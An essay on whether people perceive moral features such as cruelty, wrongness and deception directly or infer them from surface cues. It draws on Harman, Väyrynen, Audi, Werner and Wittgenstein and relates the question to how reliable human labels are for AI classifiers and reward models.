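# Are harmful and moral features of content perceived directly or inferred from surface cues?

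## What does it mean to perceive harm rather than infer it?

Moral perception is the supposed ability to see or hear that something is wrong, cruel or unjust, in roughly the way one sees that a lemon is yellow. Philosophers disagree about whether people have it. Those who doubt it mostly accept that people judge what is in front of them very fast, but hold that they do so by inference. In their view, a person perceives the ordinary features of a scene and draws a moral conclusion from them using what she already believes. The dispute matters in practice because developers of AI systems ask people to judge whether messages, images and answers are harmful or deceptive, and then use those judgements as data.

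The standard example comes from Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977). Someone turns a corner and comes upon some young hoodlums who have caught a cat. They douse it with gasoline and set it alight. Harman writes that the onlooker can see that this is wrong and does not need to infer it.

Suppose a labeller, a person who records judgements about items of content, is given the message "Nice work, as always". The message is praise if it was sent to a colleague who has just finished a difficult project, and mockery if the colleague has just missed a third deadline. A labeller who has only the message cannot tell which it is. One who has read the whole exchange may hear the mockery as quickly as Harman's onlooker sees the wrong, and may be just as surprised if anyone suggests that she inferred it.

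### Three claims in the word "directly"

Perceiving harm directly may mean judging it at once, with no sense of reasoning one's way to the judgement. Harman's example of seeing children set fire to a cat requires no more than this. He counts as an observation any opinion that results fairly directly from perceiving something, and he thinks that all observation depends on theory. To see that the children are burning a cat, an onlooker must already know a good deal about children, cats, gasoline and burning. In the same sense, someone who holds a moral view, consciously or not, can observe that an act is right or wrong. Harman accepts that such judgements can be immediate, but he denies that they are evidence of moral facts, because the onlooker's moral sensibility seems enough to explain why she made them.

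A stronger claim is that at least some moral properties can figure in the contents of perceptual experience. Väyrynen (2017) formulates this thesis in *Doubts about Moral Perception* in order to reject it. The content of an experience is roughly the way it presents the world as being, and a good way to identify it is to ask what would make the experience inaccurate. If a white lemon looks yellow under a yellow lamp, the experience is inaccurate, whatever the person believes. Applied to the cat, the claim is that the onlooker's experience itself presents the act as wrong or cruel. If the act were somehow innocent, her experience would be inaccurate as well as her opinion. Perceptualism is the view that experience represents some moral features. Inferentialism is the view that moral impressions result from transitions in thought that start from non-moral perception.

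Perception can also differ from inference in how it justifies beliefs. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, argues that in ordinary perception, when it seems to you that there is a hand in front of you, that experience alone gives you some justification for believing there is. You need no supporting beliefs, although other beliefs can defeat the justification, as when you learn that the hand is wax. Erich Jones, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, extends this idea to the claim that sensory experiences justify some moral beliefs without inference. Confusingly, he uses "perceptualist" for someone who holds this claim about justification, which is separate from the claim about content.

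Each of the three can hold while the other two fail. *Rich or Thin?* (Siegel and Byrne, 2015), a written debate between two philosophers of perception, contains an example of speed alone. A visitor to Siegel's office notices a piece of fruit on her desk and almost at once believes that it is round and green, that it is an apple, that it is edible, and that Siegel likes apples. The debaters disagree about whether the visitor perceives much of this, but they agree that she doesn't perceive the last item. If Siegel turns out to dislike apples, the visitor's belief is mistaken but her experience was accurate. The belief also depends on another one, roughly that people keep food they like on their desks.

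To illustrate content alone, we can adapt an example of Siegel's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows. Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and when she meets him her fear makes his face look angry. (Philosophers call such an influence of beliefs, desires or emotions on experience cognitive penetration.) Suppose instead that the angry look appears only after half a minute of anxious staring, and that a friend then explains to Jill how her fear is affecting what she sees. Jack may still look angry to her, much as the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But she now has no good reason to believe that he is angry, whether she had some justification until the friend spoke, as Pryor's theory implies, or never had any, as his critics would say.

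Justification alone is harder to illustrate, because any example depends on which theory of knowledge one accepts. Harman describes a doctor who could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. A reader may need a minute to take in the details before it strikes her that the doctor must not do it. Nobody has performed the act, so she has no experience of it that could include its wrongness. Intuitionists hold that the way the case strikes her justifies her belief without an argument. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, thinks they can account for imagined cases much more easily than defenders of moral perception can.

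Some philosophers tie justification more closely to content than this. Under the matching content constraint, a visual experience immediately justifies a belief only if what one believes is part of the content of the experience. Anyone who accepts this principle and thinks sight directly justifies a moral belief must also accept that moral features are visible. Sarah McGrath's account, which Wodak discusses, does not rely on this principle. In her example, you see a frustrated adult strike a child across the face in a grocery store parking lot. McGrath holds that you can know by perception that the adult acted wrongly, even if your visual experience contains little beyond colours and shapes, because the experience prompts the belief without any inference.

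### Inference that nobody notices

People confuse these claims partly because they think of inference as something they notice themselves doing. Some inference is explicit, as when a labeller works down a written list, notes that a post names a private person and gives her address, and concludes that the post puts her in danger. But Väyrynen also counts as inference cases in which the person cannot state the premises and does not know that she has drawn a conclusion. In his example, a physicist named Marie looks at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and immediately "sees" a proton go by, because training has made the inference habitual. Väyrynen finds no compelling reason to say that the proton is part of her visual experience when a trained judgement would explain her response equally well, and he suspects that the same is true of the burning cat.

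Wodak gives a more everyday example, the words "this sentence are ungrammatical". A fluent reader knows immediately that something is wrong but would probably struggle to state the rule accurately. If she is nevertheless applying a rule, people might also apply moral rules that they could not write down. A labeller's sincere report that she "just saw" the harm is therefore good evidence that she judged quickly, but poor evidence that she perceived the harm rather than inferred it.

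Some theorists of vision hold that ordinary seeing involves unconscious inference. Wodak points out that even if they are right, we can't conclude anything from this about what justifies the beliefs we form by looking. You might believe that the adult struck the child because of an unconscious inference from complicated premises, and still not know those premises, or know them less well than you know what you saw.

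### What there is to perceive

Whether someone can see cruelty depends partly on what else people can see. Philosophers usually list colour, shape, texture, brightness, motion and spatial position as low-level properties and call all others high-level, such as being a pine tree, being afraid or causing something to fall. Helton, in *Recent Issues in High-Level Perception*, gives the example of a cat lounging in a hammock. On one view, you see only coloured shapes. On another, you also see the cat as a cat and the bulge in the fabric as caused by its weight. Helton concedes that dividing properties by list looks unprincipled. Väyrynen suggests a rationale for the division, that we perceive high-level properties, if we perceive them at all, by perceiving other properties. Moral properties would then be higher-level than most, because one would see the wrong done to the burning cat partly by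 seeing its distress, which is itself a high-level property.

Surface cues fall on both sides of this division. A surface cue is a feature that a person can notice without judging the harm, such as a swear word, blood, a confident tone or poor image quality. Blur is low-level, but a swear word is not, because recognising one requires knowing the language. A labeller can still spot a swear word without considering whether the message hurts anyone. In Harman's scene, the flames are a surface cue but the cat's pain is not, because the pain is a large part of the harm.

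Moral philosophers also distinguish thin from thick properties. (Siegel and Byrne call low-level visual properties "thin" too, but in an unrelated sense.) Applying a thin moral concept, such as wrong or bad, only evaluates an act, while applying a thick one, such as cruel or deceitful, also involves a substantial amount of non-evaluative description, according to Väyrynen (2016) in *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also says something about suffering and the agent's attitude to it. "Harmful" is arguably nearer the thin end, because it doesn't specify what kind of damage the item does or to whom.

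Thick properties such as cruelty look like the better candidates for perception, because more of what they consist in can be observed. But philosophers dispute whether words like "cruel" are evaluative in meaning at all. If they are not, a person who sees cruelty has not seen anything moral in the relevant sense. Faraci, in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2014), adds a second difficulty. Even if seeing cruelty counts as moral perception, a theory that traces all moral knowledge back to perception would need our knowledge of right and wrong to rest on our knowledge of things like cruelty, and he highly doubts that it does.

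### Why cruelty and deception differ

"Cruel" and "deceptive" are both thick labels, but they differ greatly in how much evidence an observer has for applying them. Most of what makes the burning of the cat cruel can be observed in the street. The purpose also matters, since a vet who cauterises a wound burns an animal too, but does so to treat it. Purposes like these often show in the act and its setting, for example in the gasoline or the hoodlums' laughter.

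Deception depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Saying something false is an honest mistake if the speaker believes it, and a true statement can be deceptive if the speaker chose it to mislead. In the earlier example, the sender of "Nice work, as always" might instead think the work is bad and hope that his colleague will hand it in and fail. That exchange could match the sincere one word for word, so reading the whole thread, which was enough to expose the mockery, might not reveal the deception.

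Byrne uses a story to show how loose the verb "see" is. A philosopher steps into a hotel elevator on her way to a book exhibit, where she plans to kill her publisher. The stranger inside sees that she is nervous, but not that she is going to the exhibit or why. In a loose sense he does see a philosopher who plans to commit murder, because she is one and he sees her. Likewise, anyone who reads a lie has read something deceptive, but a labeller has to recognise that it is deceptive, and the text may give her only a slight cue, like the philosopher's nervousness. She may still get a strong impression, as in Väyrynen's example of finding a used-car salesman untrustworthy without being able to say why. Experiments on lie detection can measure how often such impressions pick out actual lies.

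### What labels are for

To build a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, developers adjust it until its outputs match the labels on a set of items as closely as possible. The classifier then sorts material that no labeller will read. To build a reward model, developers ask labellers which of two answers from a language model is better and train a second model to predict the choice. The second model's scores then guide further training of the first. In an audit, the auditor counts each departure from the labels as an error by the system. Developers also have language models do some of the labelling, but they commonly check those models against human labels, so the question of whether human labellers perceive harm or infer it remains.

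A mistaken label is hard to notice in any of these settings, because the label is what everyone checks against. The usual safeguard is to have several people label the same items and measure how often they agree. High agreement does not guarantee validity, the degree to which the labels track the feature they are meant to record. Suppose that 10 of 100 messages are harmful and 20 contain a swear word, but only 3 are both. Two labellers who flag only the messages with swear words will agree on all 100. They will also miss 7 harmful messages and flag 17 harmless ones, so they will label 76 correctly, fewer than the 90 that someone who flagged nothing would get right.

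How much we should trust a label therefore depends on how the labeller arrived at it. If people perceive cruelty directly, a label of "cruel" is like a report of colour. We would want observers with normal sensitivity and a clear view, and a disputed item would call for another look. If the label comes from trained inference, it depends partly on the labeller's background beliefs, and two attentive people may disagree because they started from different premises. The labeller could also easily respond to a surface cue instead of the harm without noticing, since she doesn't notice the inference either. A closer look may not help with deception on either account, if what makes the message deceptive isn't in the message. We can test these ideas by showing people a scene for a fraction of a second and asking what they took in, or by showing them a polite threat and a friendly greeting full of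 swearing and seeing which they call harmful.

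## Are cruelty and wrongness part of what we see, or added by trained inference?

When Harman's onlooker rounds the corner, she sees flames and a struggling cat, she flinches, and the act strikes her as wrong, all without her noticing these as separate events. Väyrynen and the perceptualists he argues against agree on this. They also agree that she needed training and background beliefs to respond this way, and that her experience would feel different if the act left her indifferent. They disagree about whether the wrongness is part of what she sees, as perceptualists think. Väyrynen compares her to someone who hears strange noises in a dark forest and feels frightened. The fear is part of that person's overall experience, but not part of what they hear. Väyrynen thinks the wrongness of burning the cat belongs to the onlooker's experience in the same way.

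### Seeing wrongness through its grounds

A dog can see a stabbing but does not perceive its wrongness. *Moral Perception Defended* (Audi, 2015) starts from this difference between perceiving something that is wrong and perceiving it morally. Audi's account of what the dog lacks is the mildest form of perceptualism.

In Audi's view, we perceive many things by perceiving other things, just as we do many things by doing other things. A woman greets a friend by raising her hand, but she doesn't raise her hand by doing anything else. Likewise, she sees a tree by seeing its colours and shape, but she doesn't see those by seeing anything else. She can see that an act is wrong only by way of the features that make it wrong, such as its being a lie, a stabbing or a broken promise. She perceives the wrong when she sees these grounds and has a felt sense of wrongness that blends with what she sees.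 The feeling may be revulsion, or merely a sense that something doesn't fit. In one example, a bystander at a food distribution sees a family get a larger box than the other, bigger families in the queue. She may sense the injustice straight away, without reasoning about who needs what.

Audi concedes that seeing a wrong depends partly on knowledge. Someone who watches a man slash a car's tyres will not see a wrong unless she knows, or at least assumes, that the car isn't his. He also concedes that wrongness has no sensory appearance of its own. A person who feels a box in the dark can map its size and shape from her sensations, but the experience of injustice involves no such mapping.

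The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objects that adding outrage to the sight of a stabbing does not give the experience moral content. Audi replies that the outrage is integrated with the sight, not just added to it, and that the experience represents the wrong by representing its grounds. But Väyrynen points out that Audi does not hold that wrongness itself is part of the content of the experience. An inferentialist could therefore accept most of what Audi says about the bystander, including that her feeling merges with the sight of the boxes.

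### How emotion might change what a person sees

Preston Werner and Robert Cowan have developed a stronger view, that moral properties can themselves be part of the content of experience. Werner (2016) defends it for badness in *Seeing Right from Wrong*. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how this happens, because the eye has no receptors for badness. The mechanism usually proposed is cognitive penetration. A later paper, *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, illustrates it with a grey banana, which looks yellower than it is, apparently because the viewer knows what colour bananas usually are.

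In the moral case, the onlooker would first see the scene in ordinary terms, as a cat on fire. This would cause distress, shaped partly by her existing moral beliefs. The distress would then change her visual experience by adding badness to it. Werner also allows a simpler possibility, that emotions are themselves a way of perceiving. In that case, her distress would present the act as bad without changing her visual experience, much as a hiker's fear may present the snake at his feet as dangerous.

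Either way, a moral label would be less like a report of colour than it first appeared. If moral beliefs help to shape what people see, two labellers with equally good eyes could look at the same photograph and only one of them see cruelty in it. An auditor who accepted perceptualism would still need to know something about the labellers' moral views. (Whether such an experience could justify a belief is a separate question.)

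### The causal objection

A lemon affects the light that reaches the eye, but it is hard to say what the wrongness of an act affects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this worry into an argument:

1. To perceive a property, a person must stand in the right causal relation to it.
2. Nobody can stand in that relation to a moral property.
3. Therefore nobody can perceive a moral property.

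Justin McBrayer replies that the objection fails on each of three popular views of what moral properties are. Some philosophers think they resemble colours. On this view, other properties of a chair, rather than its brownness, cause us to see brown, yet we still see the chair's colour. We could see goodness or wrongness in the same way. Others identify moral properties with natural ones, which can affect us as chairs and cars do. Non-naturalists reject this, but they accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect. McBrayer thinks this is enough, because anyone who sees the moral property also sees the natural features that fix it. Those features affect her, so it is no accident if her belief is right.

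The comparison with colour seems sound as far as it goes. Audi makes a similar point about recognising a woman called Rosaria at an airport. His experience is caused mostly by the colours and shapes he sees, yet he still recognises her. The reply on behalf of naturalists is less secure than it looks, because a natural property can have effects without being visible. If an act were wrong because it produced less happiness than some alternative, much of what made it wrong would lie in the future. McBrayer's reply on behalf of non-naturalists depends on two assumptions a critic may reject. He assumes that people can see properties that depend on natural ones in this way, and that a merely non-accidental connection is enough, although premise 1 requires a causal one.

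Väyrynen raises the related difficulty that the grounds of a moral property often include social and historical facts that nobody perceives. The hoodlums' cruelty happens in plain view, but whether an eviction is unjust may depend on a promise the landlord made years earlier. If we see moral properties by seeing their grounds, it is unclear what we see when some of those grounds can't be seen.

However, the causal objection also seems to apply to perception of non-moral properties. The colours and shapes of a pine tree seem enough to cause someone's experience of it, so the property of being a pine plays no causal role. Anyone who thinks this rules out seeing wrongness should also deny that foresters see pines as pines.

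### The looks objection

Even if wrongness could affect us, it doesn't seem to look like anything. Reiland (2021), in *On Experiencing Moral Properties*, states the objection this way:

1. People can experience moral properties only if there is a way that moral properties look.
2. There is no way that moral properties look.
3. Therefore people cannot experience moral properties.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McBrayer replies that "look" has several meanings and that the objection fails on every one he considers. The critic might mean that moral properties have no normal look that everyone shares. But a car appears differently to each person standing around it, and we don't conclude that cars have no normal look. Or the critic might mean that wrongness has no single look that it normally presents to one person. Danger, unlike red, has no such look either. A rattlesnake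 and a loaded gun look nothing alike, yet we still seem to tell by looking that both are dangerous, and if we do, premise 1 is false.

The encyclopedia calls this incomplete because McBrayer never addresses the meaning critics most likely intend, which is what it is like to have the property before one's eyes. The danger example is also open to doubt, because it does not support perceptualism if people infer that the snake is dangerous from its shape and what they know about snakes.

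Cowan suggests a different reply, that wrongness might look some way in a looser sense than colours do. A cat behind a picket fence looks like a whole cat, although the slats hide parts of it, and a pine looks like a pine to someone who knows pines. Reiland argues that neither case resembles seeing wrongness. When we see the whole cat, we sense one shape that continues behind the slats, and nothing like this happens when the burning of a cat strikes us as wrong. We recognise a pine by matching what we see with a remembered look. Burning a cat, cheating on a wife and committing corporate fraud have no look in common, so no remembered look could match them all.

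Reiland thinks the best comparison is with hearing what words mean. "Eye doctor" and "ophthalmologist" mean the same but sound different, so if a fluent listener hears meanings, her knowledge of the language must shape her auditory experience directly, without relying on any typical sound. An emotion or a judgement could shape moral experience in the same way, which would let a perceptualist reject premise 1. But many philosophers, including Reiland, deny that we hear meanings. They think that we hear words and understand them, and that the understanding is thought rather than perception. The comparison shows how a perceptualist could answer the looks objection, but it is not evidence that emotion or judgement changes what we see.

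### Two people watch the same fire

The best-known attempt to give that reason adapts an argument from Siegel. Suppose someone who has never seen a pine takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed grove. At first a colleague has to point them out. After some weeks she spots them immediately, and looking at the grove now feels different. Siegel proposes that the best explanation is a change in the content of her experience, which now presents some trees as pines.

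This pattern of argument, the method of phenomenal contrast, starts with two experiences that are as similar as possible, except that only one of them might plausibly present the property in question. One then establishes that they feel different and compares explanations of the difference. If the best explanation is that only one experience presents the property, we have some reason to think that people perceive it. Siegel uses the same method for causation. A viewer watches two silhouettes on a screen. In one scene, the first shape bumps into the second, which rolls away. In the other, the second shape starts moving whenever the first one does and keeps a steady distance from it. Siegel says that if the two scenes feel different, it is because the viewer sees one thing cause another only in the first.

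Werner doubts that one person's moral learning would make a good test. He thinks someone who comes to understand subtle sexual harassment may begin to perceive it where they noticed nothing before, but he expects critics to dispute such examples. He therefore compares two people, as one might compare a colour-blind person with someone who can read the number hidden in red and green dots. Norma is a typical adult. Pathos can work out what others feel from their faces, voices and circumstances, but feels nothing in response to their distress. Both come upon Harman's hoodlums burning a cat.

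Werner cites experiments as evidence that the scene would feel different to them. In one, adults who scored highly on a standard psychopathy checklist looked at pictures of sad faces. Their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, changed much less than a control group's. In another, experimenters startled people with a noise while they looked at pictures. Ordinary participants startled more strongly when the picture was unpleasant, such as one of a mutilated animal, than when it was pleasant. High scorers startled about equally with both kinds of picture. Werner admits that these physiological measurements do not prove that the two groups' experiences feel different, though it would be surprising if they felt the same.

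Reiland breaks the argument into steps, which we can shorten to these:

1. Norma's overall experience feels different from Pathos's.
2. If their overall experiences feel different, so do their perceptual experiences.
3. If their perceptual experiences feel different, they present different properties.
4. If they present different properties, the difference is that only Norma's presents the act as wrong.
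5. Therefore Norma's perceptual experience presents the act as wrong.

Werner supports the argument for badness by ruling out other explanations of why the scene horrifies Norma but not Pathos. A difference in moral belief would not explain it, because Pathos could learn a rule against burning cats, practise until he applied it quickly, and still feel nothing. A difference in desire would not explain it either, because Pathos might want the suffering to end only because someone paid him $500 for every cat he saved, and still feel nothing. Norma might even want the cat to go on burning because she knows that a villain will otherwise shoot the hoodlums, and she would still be horrified. Werner also argues that Norma is not perceiving some extra non-moral fact, such as the cat's pain, since people like Pathos recognise pain perfectly well. Finally, Werner replies that most philosophers and psychologists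 reject the idea that her distress is a raw feeling that represents nothing, because emotions are about things.

He also gives a positive reason: Norma's response is a fairly reliable sign that something bad is happening, she would not easily have it otherwise, and it leads her to believe that something bad is happening. Philosophers often conclude that a mental state connected with a property in these ways represents that property. All of this assumes that there are moral facts and that Norma is reasonably good at noticing them. The abstract of Werner's published article, *Moral perception and the contents of experience*, states the first assumption.

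Reiland rejects premise 2. Norma has strong feelings about the cat and Pathos has none, and this could be the whole difference between their experiences, even if they see the same things. Werner's method of elimination is weakest here, because his variations change what Norma and Pathos believe or want but never remove Norma's emotional response or give Pathos one. To answer Reiland, Werner has to argue that emotion either is a kind of perception or alters vision. Anyone who rejects both theories can still explain the contrast by emotion alone, so the contrast will mainly persuade people who already accept one of them and hardly need persuading.

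The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Pathos may be a bad choice for the comparison. Psychologists disagree about what is wrong with people like him, and he may lack the moral concepts he would need. If his visual system works just like Norma's, he might even perceive the badness but not react to it.

### A trained step in thought

Väyrynen discusses nearly the same pair under the names Norma and Alex. He stipulates that both come to regard the act as bad, but Alex has to figure it out. Väyrynen proposes that both move from what they see, together with moral beliefs they already hold, to the thought that the act is bad. Alex is aware of working it out, while Norma takes the step instantly and feels revulsion and pity because the same moral beliefs have shaped her emotions. Her step may be more like recognising a pattern she couldn't describe than making an inference.

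He then objects to Werner's positive reason using the case of Marie, the physicist who "sees" protons. Her response reliably tracks protons, she wouldn't easily have it in their absence, and it leads her to believe that a proton has passed. If these connections were enough to show what her experience represents, protons would be part of what she sees. Cowan tentatively accepts that they might be. Väyrynen thinks an argument that settles the matter so quickly must have left something out, since what Marie has learnt to say when she looks into the cloud chamber differs from what she visually experiences.

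In Väyrynen's next example, Greg, an experienced winemaker, says that he tastes various qualities in a wine and uses them to classify it as fine or not. Michael, a connoisseur, says that he can also taste the fineness itself. Väyrynen sees no reason to think that Michael has any knowledge, training or ability to discriminate that Greg lacks. Greg sometimes reaches his verdict at once, and Michael sometimes has to think. They seem to differ in how immediate their judgements usually are and how closely those judgements merge with their pleasure, which we can explain without supposing that Michael tastes fineness.

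The most important part of Väyrynen's case is that many different kinds of things prompt moral experiences. A child living on the street may strike us as a terrible sight, and so may a photograph of the child. Thuds and cries from a dark alley disturb people who hear or vividly imagine them. We can be appalled to read that a man pushed someone off a footbridge. Väyrynen thinks we use the same ability in all these cases. It takes input from sight, hearing, imagination or belief and produces the thought that something is bad, often with strong feeling.

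He therefore claims that his account is simpler and more unified. It is simpler because it mentions only habitual transitions in thought and emotional dispositions, which everyone already accepts. It is more unified because a perceptualist must explain our judgement by moral perception when we see the cat burning and by something else when we read a report of it. He also thinks perceptualism is more complicated than its defenders suggest when they compare seeing wrongness with seeing pines. A forester's knowledge has to enrich her experience only once, by adding the kind of tree to the colours and shapes, whereas the onlooker's experience would need enriching twice, first with the cat's distress and then with the wrongness of the act. Cowan suggested to him that the two might happen together, because the sight could set off a cluster of associated beliefs and feelings. Väyrynen sees no reason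 why this would always happen.

One perceptualist reply comes from Werner, who notes that nobody explains a forester's new experience of pines by appealing to intuition, and asks why the moral case should be different. He is addressing philosophers who think that Norma has an intuition Pathos lacks, but he could put the same question to Väyrynen. Väyrynen answers that we have to assess each high-level property separately, and that moral cases involve emotion in a way that the pine case doesn't.

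Whether Väyrynen's account is simpler also depends on empirical facts. For the sake of argument, Väyrynen grants that beliefs and emotions can alter perception, and that people may perceive properties such as being a pine. If so, a perceptualist also needs no new mechanism, because she can apply one we already have reason to accept to one more kind of property. If psychologists found that emotion hardly ever changes what people see, Väyrynen's account would be much simpler than the perceptualist's.

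The argument from unity seems harder to answer. A description of cruelty can produce the same pity and revulsion as the sight of it, sometimes nearly as strongly. A perceptualist might reply that people also recognise pines both by sight and from a description, and that this doesn't show that nobody sees pines. The cases differ, though, because a description of a pine doesn't usually give a forester anything much like the experience of standing in front of one. Perceptualists can say they only meant to explain some moral experiences, but then they need a separate account of the rest. This matters for AI labelling because so much of the work is reading. A labeller who reads a threat sees only letters and words, so anyone who claims she literally sees the harm must first explain how a reader can perceive what a sentence means.

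Audi replies that inference means drawing a conclusion, not just processing information. He says that the mind has shortcuts, and that a person may hold a belief she could have inferred without having inferred it. He counts a belief as inferential only if it is based on another belief, and he holds that perceptual beliefs are not, even when other beliefs have influenced them. Väyrynen need not deny this, because he allows that Norma's step may be a kind of pattern recognition. The two philosophers still disagree mainly about whether the justification for her belief depends on her other moral beliefs.

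### Rudeness, cruelty and lies

Most of these arguments concern thin properties such as wrongness. Dancy argues from thick ones, saying he can perceive the rudeness of a gesture, the caring nature of a response, or that it is someone's turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Phenomenology* quotes his view that moral perception, if it makes sense at all, should be "the ordinary perception of moral objects". Väyrynen finds the appeal to thick properties attractive but risky, given the dispute over whether words like "rude" and "cruel" are evaluative in meaning.

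Väyrynen thinks that his explanation works just as well if cruelty is evaluative, because we can retell the story of Norma and Alex with "cruel" in place of "bad". Both see the flames and the cat's agony and hear the laughter. The cruelty strikes Norma immediately, while Alex concludes that this is the sort of thing people call cruel.

In reply to a reviewer's question, Reiland says he thinks cruel acts, like wrong ones, have no typical look. A medieval torturer is cruel to his prisoner, and a lukewarm lover is cruel if he flirts with someone else in front of you to hurt you, but the two scenes may have nothing visible in common. Some rude gestures do have a typical look. Anyone who knows what a raised middle finger looks like can recognise one as a forester recognises a pine. But they recognise only the gesture itself, which is a surface cue, and close friends may exchange it as a joke.

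Audi discusses an insult that only a listener familiar with the local conventions would notice. He says that her knowledge lets her hear the wrong, while an outsider could only infer it. An inferentialist would say she has learnt to make the inference quickly. Audi's example of hearing a lie raises the problem more sharply. We watch a man receive change for a hundred-dollar bill, and a moment later he tells a friend who needs a small loan that he has no more cash. We may hear the lie as he tells it, but only because we saw the change. A listener who hadn't seen it could hear the same words in the same voice and notice nothing.

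Dancy and Audi also disagree about whether one can perceive a property without perceiving what it depends on. Dancy thinks a person can perceive that a cliff is dangerous without perceiving the features that make it so. Audi finds this surprising, and says the person must at least see the steep slope or the slippery-looking rock. A labeller who finds a message cruel but can't connect the cruelty with anything in it could still have perceived cruelty on Dancy's view, but probably hasn't on Audi's.

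### What evidence could separate the two views

People's reports of their experience will not settle the question, since Marie sincerely says that she sees protons. Showing that moral beliefs influence moral experience is not enough either. Philosophers often define cognitive penetration by whether the experience would have been different without the belief. Väyrynen points out that Norma's case meets this condition on both accounts. Her overall experience would have been different without her moral beliefs, whether those beliefs affected her vision or only what she then thought and felt.

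If moral appearances persist against a person's beliefs, as visual illusions do, that might be evidence that they are perceptual. Väyrynen describes a drawing in which a black box covers the middle of what looks like one extremely long horse. The other horses in the picture make it clear that there must be two horses behind the box, but we still see one. Similarly, a utilitarian might be convinced that burning the cat is justified by some greater good, yet it might still strike her as wrong. But habits of thought and emotion can also survive a change of belief, so her case fits both perception and trained inference. Väyrynen suspects that moral appearances are less persistent than visual ones. Many people who give up eating meat on principle find that a plate of meat begins to strike them differently. He admits that this is anecdotal, and a careful study of such converts would be useful.

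Väyrynen puts more weight on how people check their impressions. Someone who wonders whether a barn is only a façade walks round it or looks more closely. Someone who wonders whether an act was really wrong usually imagines it from another person's point of view or tries to think of a relevant fact she has overlooked, which is how one would check an inference. But people do sometimes check moral impressions by looking again. In Audi's example, a domineering man shakes hands with a smaller man of lower status and squeezes until the hand turns red. An observer may realise only later that he has witnessed an intimidation, and Audi says that he could have seen it at the time if he had been more alert. Väyrynen can reply that a second look would reveal only the squeeze and the redness, and that the observer would still have to infer the intimidation.

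Researchers could show everyone the same photograph of a man holding a hot instrument to a dog's leg, and tell half of them that he is a vet and the other half that he is a torturer. They could then give both groups a visual task that doesn't ask for a moral opinion, such as choosing which of several slightly altered faces matches the man's. If the people told he was a torturer consistently chose a crueller face, and the researchers could rule out guessing and faulty memory, the story would seem to have changed what they saw. This would not establish perceptualism about cruelty. As Väyrynen observes, beliefs might alter only the low-level properties we perceive, so the participants might have seen a harder line to the man's mouth and inferred the cruelty. If the story made no difference to the task, perceptualism about vision would lose some of its support, but Werner could still say that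 we perceive cruelty through the emotion itself. Heather Logue has suggested that there is no definite fact about whether natural kinds such as pines are part of the content of an experience. If the same is true of cruelty, no experiment could settle the question.

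## Is there a middle position between seeing and inferring?

Perceptualists and inferentialists both assume that when an act strikes someone as cruel, the impression is part of either what she perceives or what she then thinks. Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses at length experiences that don't fit easily into either category in part II, section xi of his *Philosophical Investigations*. He gives no moral examples, but several philosophers have since used his remarks to explain how people might see value. Others look for a middle position in attention or emotion.

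### Seeing the same drawing differently

Wittgenstein's best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a line drawing that people can see as a duck's head or a rabbit's head, but never as both at once. When someone who has seen only the duck suddenly sees the rabbit, the bill turns into a pair of ears. Wittgenstein writes, "I see that it has not changed, and yet I see it differently," and calls this experience noticing an aspect.

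In *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception's Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*, Dinishak warns against treating the duck-rabbit as typical of aspect perception, because there one aspect replaces another. When the blotches in a puzzle picture become a Dalmatian sniffing the ground, the dog doesn't replace any other animal. Similarly, you may suddenly notice a likeness between two faces, while someone beside you sees both faces just as clearly and misses it. Moral cases often seem closer to these examples. A remark that suddenly sounds cruel may not have sounded like anything in particular before.

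Wittgenstein distinguishes aspects from colours and shapes. He thinks that when an aspect lights up, we perceive a relation between the object and other objects, whereas a colour is a property of the object itself. But he also denies that we first see something neutral and then interpret it. Yuan and Lariguet explain this in *Percepción de aspectos morales* with his example of a textbook drawing that can be seen as a glass cube or as an upturned open box. If "I see it as a box" were an indirect description of some plainer visual experience, we should be able to describe that experience directly, and Wittgenstein thinks we can't. He describes seeing an aspect as "half visual experience, half thought", but he doesn't think the two can be separated.

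This describes the experience without explaining it, and an inferentialist may suspect that the thought follows the looking too fast for anyone to notice. The duck-rabbit gives us some reason to doubt that. If a friend convinces you that the drawing also shows a rabbit, you can believe him completely and still see only the duck, so seeing the rabbit must involve more than concluding that it is there.

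Seeing an aspect also depends on thought. Someone who has no idea what rabbits look like can't see the drawing as a rabbit. Dinishak says a person must learn to apply the words "apex" and "base" before they can see a triangle as hanging from its apex. Wittgenstein also imagines people who have normal eyesight but are "aspect-blind", and compares their condition to lacking a musical ear. Dinishak distinguishes two possible forms of aspect-blindness. In the first, people could see the duck on one occasion and the rabbit on another, and know that the drawing allows both, but would never experience the switch. In the second, no aspect would ever strike them, so they would never notice a likeness between two faces or find the figure in a puzzle picture.

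### Seeing sadness and seeing red

Defenders of moral perception have more often compared value with colour. John McDowell and David Wiggins, who made this comparison famous, rely on three similarities. First, we can't explain what it is to be red or cruel without mentioning how people respond. Second, we don't simply project colour or value onto the world, since a thing can look red without being red, and an act can seem good without being good. Third, we recognise both colour and value without working anything out from evidence.

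De Mesel, in *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*, argues that seeing another person's sadness has all three features as well. It involves our responses. A woman may be sad without looking it, or look sad to someone who knows she isn't. And we sometimes see that she is sad without inferring it. De Mesel says his comparison concerns seeing emotions, and nobody sees their own, so it isn't open to the objection that people can't be wrong about their own sadness in the way they can be wrong about a colour.

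He then argues that where value differs from colour, it mostly resembles emotion. It makes sense to ask someone to try to see a tearful face as happy, or an apparently selfish act as kind, but not to try to see a white wall as black. Wittgenstein calls aspects "subject to the will" in this sense, but he doesn't mean that we choose what we see. An aspect may strike us when we aren't trying, and trying may fail.

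Education also matters more for sensitivity to others' feelings and to right and wrong than it does for seeing colours. Children soon learn to tell colours apart and aren't expected to keep improving, but we expect people to develop this sensitivity throughout their lives. We call those who become exceptionally good at it wise, a word we don't use for skill at telling colours apart.

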